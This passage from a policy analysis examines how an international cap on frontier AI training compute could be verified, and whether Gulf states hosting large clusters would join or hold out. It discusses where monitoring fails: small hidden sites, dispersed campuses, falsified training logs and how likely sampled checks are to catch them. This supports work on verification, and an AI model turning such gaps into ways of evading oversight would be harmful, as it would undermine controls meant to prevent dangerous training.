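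The lower the cap on training, the more accurate the chip inventory must be. Suppose inspectors lost track of 1 percent of a 500,000-chip cluster. The missing 5,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in 2.3 days, so the error would defeat that limit. The same chips would need about 32 years to perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP, so the error would hardly matter under a limit set near today's frontier.

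#### Visiting the sites

Inspectors could compare serial numbers with the inventory, seal equipment and install cameras, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. These methods are ready, but using them would require the agreement of the states concerned and an agency with trained staff. Remote location checks could help between visits, but Scher and colleagues don't think remote methods could replace visits yet, because an owner could refuse to install the necessary software.

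#### Power and satellite images

Electricity data show the maximum number of chips a site can run, and satellite images show its approximate size. These methods work well for finding an undeclared gigawatt campus but poorly for a ten-megawatt site, which might look like an ordinary warehouse. Ten megawatts would power 3,200 to 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP within four days.

#### Finding out what the chips are doing

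Inspectors who relied on a developer's own logs would have to verify that the logs were true. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this. Chips would occasionally record a short fingerprint of the model's weights during training. The developer would later disclose its training data and settings, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces of the run on a computer they trusted. If the results did not match the fingerprints, inspectors would know that the developer had given a false account.

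Inspectors can check a large cluster with a fairly small random sample. If 1 percent of the recorded work is false and inspectors check 300 random pieces, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false piece (1 − 0.99^300). They would miss smaller deceptions more often. Even 1 percent of a gigawatt cluster's work over a year comes to between 1.0 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, at least a hundred times the MIRI cap.

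Two honest runs can give slightly different results because chips round numbers in different orders, so inspectors would also need to know how much difference to allow. Developers would have to put valuable data and code on the checking computer, and a Chinese company would be reluctant to trust a computer under American control.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, is the broadest recent study. It identifies six largely independent verification approaches that states could eventually use together. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The monitoring devices would not depend on the chips' own security, and a whistleblower might reveal a training run that every device had missed. A cheater would have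 to defeat every approach in use. But when the study was published, many of the necessary technologies did not exist or had not been seriously tested against attacks.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of new chips | How many chips exist and who received them | Feasible now with manufacturers' help |
| Inventory of existing chips | Where older chips are | Partial; gaps are likely |
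| Site inspection | Whether declared chips are present | Ready in principle; needs consent and staff |
| Satellite and power data | Large sites and their approximate capacity | In use for large sites; weak for small ones |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Plans and activities that the company hides | Usable now; depends on protection for staff |
| Monitoring devices and repeated calculations | What a cluster is training, and how much compute it uses | Not ready for use between rival states |

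For the next few years, governments could probably check that a third country had no secret gigawatt cluster. They would have much more trouble proving that a declared cluster was doing only what its operator reported. Until the devices improve, inspectors would need a permanent presence at the site, the kind of access a host state can most easily withdraw.

### Why offshore sites might be manageable

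Gigawatt data centres are hard to conceal because they take years to build and need a lot of power and cooling equipment, and the companies involved usually want publicity. Among third countries, the UAE, France and India have the most prominent plans on this scale. A negotiator could therefore begin with a short list of governments and sites. American companies would operate many of the largest clusters.

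Gulf states also import all their advanced AI chips. That dependence would matter more if the United States and China agreed to limit training. At present, a buyer facing strict US conditions on chips can threaten to turn to Huawei. If China had accepted the same limit and agreed to withhold chips from non-members, the buyer would have no comparable supplier. Any cluster it already owned would still work, so both countries would have to act before a large delivery.

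Exported chips may be easier to count than chips that stay in the United States. American export rules require suppliers to keep records of their shipments for five years, including shipments that need no licence. An inventory of the chips in Abu Dhabi, for example, could start from those records. No American agency keeps a register of the chips sold to domestic data centres. For those chips, the main problem might be convincing China that the United States had declared them all.

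A third country might also serve as neutral ground. The United States and China could put a jointly guarded computer there and use it to check each other's training runs by repeating pieces of them, without sending secrets to a rival's territory. They might also allow the largest runs only at a shared site, with inspectors from both countries present throughout. Nuclear policy offers a modest precedent. Since 2019, Kazakhstan has hosted a reserve of low-enriched uranium that the IAEA owns and controls, so that countries have less reason to make their own. The UAE gave $10 million towards it.

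The UAE would be a doubtful choice for such a site because it has sided with Washington over AI and Iran. Beijing would more readily accept Singapore or Switzerland, but Washington would still have to change its export rules before Chinese developers could use American chips there. The host could also seize a shared cluster, or an enemy could attack it. A small computer for verification is more promising, because inspectors could use it and it would provide very little help with breakout.

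### Dispersed sites and falling compute needs

The UAE reportedly plans to spread its campus across the country and put some halls underground, which would weaken the argument based on the campus's visibility. Concrete that protected the chips from Iranian drones would also protect them from a country that used force to uphold a training limit.

A large underground cluster would still be difficult to hide. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a gigawatt site has to release about a gigawatt of heat. Western intelligence agencies found Iran's Fordow enrichment plant before it began operating, even though it was inside a mountain and such plants use far less power than a gigawatt site. Hiding a 50-megawatt site is more realistic. It could power 16,000 to 25,000 chips, which would take six to ten weeks to perform 10^26 FLOP.

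Dispersing compute across sites could lengthen breakout time. If the UAE divided a gigawatt into five sites with no fast links between them, an ordinary training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would take 1.6 to 2.5 years at any one site. Inspectors could concentrate on the cables that join the sites. This approach would work less well against reinforcement learning, which needs much less traffic between sites. It would not help enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP, since each site could exceed that in a few hours.

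Better training methods are the greater threat to a limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 5 × 10^27 FLOP to train in December 2026 would take about 5.6 × 10^26 two years later. A gigawatt cluster could train it in 13 to 20 days, and a 200-megawatt cluster in 64 to 100 days. To stay equally strict, the MIRI draft's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall below two after two years and below one after three.

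Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. They expect that research limits could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and inspectors could interview them. AI agents that do research weaken this plan, since a few people with a large inference cluster might replace a big team. The UAE could allow such work in Abu Dhabi while every training run there stayed below the training cap.

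If the compute needed for training kept falling, the Gulf's gigawatt sites would eventually matter less to a training limit, because developers could train on a few thousand chips in almost any country. Enforcement would then lose the main advantage of large data centres, which is that governments can find them.

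## Would host states join such a limit or hold out?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia would probably join a training limit that the United States and China both enforced, because they would have no other large source of AI chips and could still rent out their chips for inference under the limit. If China stayed outside the limit, their choice would depend heavily on how many chips China could spare. No government has yet asked a Gulf state to make this choice, so the evidence comes from economic theory and from how Gulf states have responded to outside rules on money laundering, tax and nuclear fuel.

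### What a host could gain and lose

A state that held out could rent its chips to developers whose own governments had barred them from training. At $3 per chip-hour, a fully rented cluster of 500,000 chips earns about $13 billion a year. But a host that joined could keep most of that income by renting the chips for inference, and would give up only the premium barred developers would pay. If that premium were 50 percent, it would come to about $6.6 billion a year.

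Some of those developers might also move their staff, which would give a Gulf state the experienced researchers it lacks. Its rulers would gain prestige if the world's most capable model came from their country. They could also use the threat of holding out to bargain for something else, such as air defences.

A host state that held out could lose much more than it gained. The United States could stop supplying it with chips, force Gulf funds to sell their stakes in American developers, or reduce its military protection. Iran's attacks in 2026 made that protection more valuable to the UAE, although Iran attacked partly because the UAE hosts American forces.

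A state that stayed out of the limit would also be exposed to the dangers of the models it allowed. Its leaders would have good reason to refuse a forbidden training run, whatever they were offered, if they believed it could cause a worldwide catastrophe, but they would mostly weigh money and power if they thought the danger was exaggerated.

### A condition for joining

A host state that weighs these things up should join if:

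R + p × C > V

R is the reward for joining, and V is the value of holding out. C is how much the penalty would hurt the state, and p is the chance that other governments detect a holdout and impose the penalty. If a state joins and then cheats in secret, p depends mainly on inspections. If it openly refuses to join, there is nothing to detect, so p is the chance that other governments carry out their threats.

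Suppose two host states have similar clusters. All the numbers here are invented and are in billions of dollars a year. Each host could earn 2 from training the limit forbids, done by developers tied to it, such as state-owned ones. Other developers would pay up to 6 in total for such training and would go to whichever host charged less. Each government values the prestige and bargaining power of holding out at 1. The reward for joining is also 1, and the penalty for holding out is 10.

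While both hosts hold out, they compete for the mobile developers. *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) models this kind of competition. A haven can always ignore the mobile customers and charge its loyal ones the full price, which would earn 2 in this example. It will therefore undercut its rival only if winning the mobile customers as well would earn it at least 2. The lowest price worth charging is a quarter of the full price (2 ÷ 8). When two equal hosts compete this way, each can expect to earn only 2, so V is 3.

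If one host joins the limit, the other can charge every mobile developer the full price. Its income rises from 2 to 8, and V rises from 3 to 9.

| Situation | R | C | V | Chance of a penalty needed to make joining worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hosts are holding out | 1 | 10 | 3 | Above 20% |
| The other host has joined | 1 | 10 | 9 | Above 80% |
| The other host has joined, and the reward is larger | 5 | 10 | 9 | Above 40% |
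| The other host has joined, and Chinese chips halve the penalty | 1 | 5 | 9 | Even a certain penalty is too small |

### Why the last holdout costs the most

The example also shows why governments should try to win over the hosts together. Suppose they paid hosts to join instead of threatening them, and promised to pay both or neither. A host that refused would still face its competitor, so each would accept 3, for a total of 6. If governments approached the hosts one at a time, the first would want at least 3 and the second would want 9, for a total of at least 12. Elsayyad and Konrad conclude that closing havens one by one costs more and may never succeed completely. If governments must proceed that way, the model suggests starting with the larger havens, which for AI would mean Abu Dhabi before any smaller site.

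Tax havens have behaved much as this theory predicts. Between 2000 and early 2009, financial centres signed only about 100 agreements to exchange tax information with rich countries. In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened sanctions, and havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year, according to *The End Of Banking Secrecy?*. Johannesen and Zucman (2014) found in *The end of bank secrecy?* that tax evaders mostly moved their money to havens that had no treaty with their home country, rather than bringing it home.

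Computing power is harder to move than money. A bank can accept almost unlimited deposits, while a cluster has a fixed number of chips. The last holdout could raise its prices but could not take on much more work without new chips. An effective chip embargo would therefore keep V from rising as steeply as it does in the example.

Penalties can also hold a large agreement together. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) found that only climate agreements with minimal emission cuts are stable without penalties for outsiders, but small trade penalties could sustain a large coalition. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour, 2025) estimated that such penalties could achieve 33 to 68 percent of what ideal worldwide carbon pricing would. That partial success would be good for the climate, since every tonne of emissions avoided helps, but much less reassuring for a training limit, because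 a single holdout with a gigawatt cluster might train the model that everyone else had agreed not to build.

### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose using trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying outside an agreement. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. In one version, a certified country would license frontier developers, large training runs and data centres, and would forbid operators from renting computing power to unlicensed developers. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

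The organisation could require members to write those trade bans into their own laws. A holdout would then face the penalty automatically unless governments changed their laws, so p would be higher. Similarly, the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if that country's government does not enforce international safety standards.

The proposal would suit the Gulf in one respect, because a state without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its developers. But the import ban would be a weak threat there. Oil companies use AI, and few governments would refuse Emirati oil because its producer had used an uncertified model. The ban would do more damage to G42's plan to export AI services.

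The proposal also exempts AI that a state builds for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Abu Dhabi could plausibly claim that exemption for a G42 project, since the national security adviser controls the company.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the proposal by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major countries could start and let their trade rules draw in the rest. In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, each new member makes holding out more profitable for the others, which counts against this approach. But each new member also closes another market to holdouts, which raises the penalty for staying out. The approach would work if the penalty grew faster than the profit. That seems likely if the first members include the United States, the EU and China, and unlikely if they are mostly small markets.

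### Offering chips in return for regulation

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies mainly on controlling chip exports. His Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports to countries without international safeguards. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country until an international agency had confirmed that the country met shared safety standards. Belfield thinks the plan needs only a few chip-producing countries to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He expects them to oppose any "compute haven" that undercut their own rules.

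Belfield also argues that a holdout's stockpiled chips would soon be uncompetitive. This is true while other developers keep training larger models. If a limit stopped them, the holdout's chips would stay competitive for much longer, and an embargo, one of the main penalties for breaking the limit, would hurt the holdout less.

The threat of withholding chips might also come too late to make host states join. Belfield would first create a chip registry, then add audits and security features in the chips, and only then withhold chips from countries that did not take part. He expects this to take years or decades. G42 can buy American chips without a licence until at least April 2027, so Abu Dhabi might own a large cluster before anyone could threaten to withhold the chips for it.

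*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a larger reward as well as a threat. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep chips and dangerous models away from countries outside the agreement. The benefits could include cheaper access to models, reserved computing power for inference, or cash. A country that broke the rules could lose access to both chips and models.

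Those rewards would probably appeal more to poorer countries than to the UAE, which is rich and has already secured access to chips and American models. Abu Dhabi might prefer a guaranteed supply of chips, stronger air defences or a vote on the rules. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed reward could help a country defect, because the country might leave the agreement and keep the chips. Inference on computers in another member state would be a safer reward, since the other members could cut off access.

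O'Keefe thinks the plan would work best if private companies did most frontier development and governments regulated them in good faith. He worries that governments might be lenient towards their national champions. In the Gulf, some of the officials responsible for AI policy also run the companies, so outside inspectors would matter more there than the plan assumes.

### How Gulf states have responded to outside rules

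#### Declarations on AI

The UAE and Saudi Arabia signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and a similar ministerial statement in Seoul in 2024. In doing so, they accepted that frontier AI could cause serious harm but took on no binding duties. The signatures show that both governments are willing to take part in talks, but they provide very little evidence about whether either would give up anything valuable.

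#### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list". FATF's *United Arab Emirates' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*, based on a 2020 evaluation, called for urgent action against the criminal money that the country attracts. FATF listed the UAE in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the UAE carried out a plan of reforms, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *UAE removed from the FATF grey list*.

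The grey list carries no formal sanctions but tends to reduce foreign investment, according to AML Intelligence's *FATF to revisit decision to remove UAE from greylist after reports* (2024). The UAE continued its reforms after leaving the list. The EU removed it from its own list of high-risk countries in August 2025, and a stricter Emirati law followed in October, according to Akin's *The UAE Anti-Money Laundering Landscape* (2026). A new FATF evaluation was under way in June 2026, as Emirates 24|7's *Abdullah bin Zayed chairs meeting on anti-money laundering, countering financing of terrorism* (2026) reported.

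This is good evidence that the UAE will change its laws to protect its access to foreign money. But four years passed between the UAE's evaluation and its removal from the list, while a gigawatt cluster could complete a frontier training run in months. Four months after the removal, AML Intelligence reported that FATF would re-examine its decision because of reports of money laundering in Dubai. FATF can tolerate some failures because it aims to reduce financial crime throughout the system, but a training limit could fail because of a single run above it.

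#### The global minimum tax

In January 2025 the UAE, whose ordinary corporate tax rate is 9 percent, introduced a 15 percent minimum tax on the local profits of large multinational companies. Under the international rules, if a country taxes such profits at less than 15 percent, other countries may collect the difference. On $100 million of profit taxed at 9 percent, they could collect $6 million. The UAE could therefore gain little by holding out, and could keep that money by taxing the profit itself.

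The minimum tax succeeds by making V very small. A training limit would have no exact equivalent, because foreign governments can collect the tax that a holdout doesn't charge but can't undo a training run that it has allowed. They could partly reproduce the tax's effect by banning sales of the resulting model, which would make the run less profitable for a developer with foreign customers but would do little to discourage one that wanted the model for its own research or for its government.

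#### Breaking with China

The most encouraging precedent for the United States is the UAE's decision to give up some Chinese technology in return for American chips. In 2024 Transformer reported that G42 had said it was cutting ties with Chinese suppliers and would not deal with companies on American export blacklists. Saudi Arabia was reportedly limiting its dealings with Chinese firms. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) adds that the UAE agreed to remove Huawei equipment and to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years.

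The UAE gave up a weaker supplier to get a stronger one. Under a training limit, it would have to give up part of what it had bought. The United States also made its offer before delivering the chips, and it would have less to offer a country that already had them, unless that country badly wanted the next generation of chips.

#### Nuclear fuel

The UAE has also renounced a dangerous capability by treaty. In a 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. In return it got American cooperation for its power plants and the right to ask for new terms if Washington later gave another Middle Eastern country a better deal. Saudi Arabia refused for years to make the same promise.

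This precedent is closer to a training limit than the tax and banking cases are, but the UAE gave up less than a limit might require, because it had no enrichment industry and could easily buy fuel abroad. A limit on training would affect a multibillion-dollar cluster and an industry that its rulers already support. The clause about better terms fits Elsayyad and Konrad's advice to link the offers. Abu Dhabi would be much more likely to accept a limit if Riyadh had to accept it too.

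### The host states' case

#### Fairness

A host state could fairly object that the leading countries wrote the limit to stay ahead. The strength of this objection would depend on the cap. A cap near today's frontier would leave Gulf developers plenty of room to grow. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop Abu Dhabi's university from repeating its own work, while American companies might keep using far more capable models they had trained before the limit.

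Critics have long complained that the NPT is unfair because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for now and forbids other members from acquiring them. Belfield accepts that his chip agreement could seem unfair for the same reason, and names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as countries that might resent it. His proposal is fairer than the NPT in one way, because any country could qualify for chips by regulating frontier AI properly.

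Gulf officials could also point to the global minimum corporate tax. In 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American-owned multinationals from the rules that let other countries collect the difference when a company pays less than the minimum. A Gulf negotiator might reasonably expect Washington to seek an exemption from an AI limit as well, perhaps for military projects.

#### Sovereignty

Foreign inspectors would need access to valuable equipment and might see secrets unrelated to AI safety. Fudan University makes this objection to the draft export rule that the US withdrew in March 2026. It argues that if American officials could inspect foreign data centres and read their operating logs, those sites would increasingly become a US "enclave". A Chinese university has an interest in criticising American export rules, but many host governments would share the concern.

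Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, however, would let data centres in the kingdom operate under foreign law. Its government seems willing to share jurisdiction when it chooses the partner, receives investment in return and can end the arrangement. A host state would probably accept inspectors from an international body more readily than American officials if it had negotiated the agreement they worked under.

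#### Exclusion

The United States and China would be among the first to negotiate under both Scher and colleagues' treaty and Aguirre's plan, so host states might see the rules only after other governments had settled most of them. Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains, formed in a similar way. Its founders signed the declaration in December 2025, as The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* reported, and Qatar and the UAE joined the following month.

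Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to countries such as India and Singapore. They could matter partly because developers may train advanced models in their data centres, and partly because poorer countries have often shaped international rules. In climate negotiations, for example, some poorer countries argued that moving to low-carbon energy would hold back their growth. Abungu and colleagues consider what might happen if such countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. India could make that argument with more moral force than the wealthy Gulf states.

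Fedasiuk, in *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, warns that Washington will provoke a backlash if it treats partners as "vassals rather than stakeholders". Giving host states seats on the governing body would be an easy way to reduce that risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves places on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI. An AI agency could also reserve places for the countries with the largest clusters. Host states would then have a say in the rules, but also a chance to weaken them.

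### If China supplied the chips

In the worked example, Chinese chips halve the penalty for holding out, which makes holding out worthwhile. O'Keefe expects an American-led agreement might have to compete with Chinese offers of technology on easier terms, and he notes that China is trying to build its own chip industry. Belfield thinks American allies would probably have to start without China, which would leave Chinese chips available to a holdout.

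China probably couldn't fill a gigawatt site in the Gulf with chips in 2027. Even Huawei's large Horinger data centre has less computing power than the first phase of Stargate UAE is due to have. The American restrictions of November 2026 are also pushing Chinese developers to buy more domestic chips, which leaves fewer to export. But Chinese chips, which use a lot of electricity, might suit the Gulf better than most places, because its plentiful, cheap energy makes them easier to run.

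Beijing would also have to decide that the sale was worthwhile. Every chip it sent to Abu Dhabi would be one that Alibaba or Tencent could not use. Beijing would gain influence over a country that has sided with Washington, but it would also help create a rival developer there. The UAE would risk losing American military protection to get weaker chips at a slower rate.

Those calculations could change if Chinese production grew enough to meet domestic demand. The United States might then loosen its conditions to keep Gulf customers, and a limit backed only by Washington and its allies would be much harder to enforce. The threat to withhold American chips is therefore likely to be stronger in the next few years than later.
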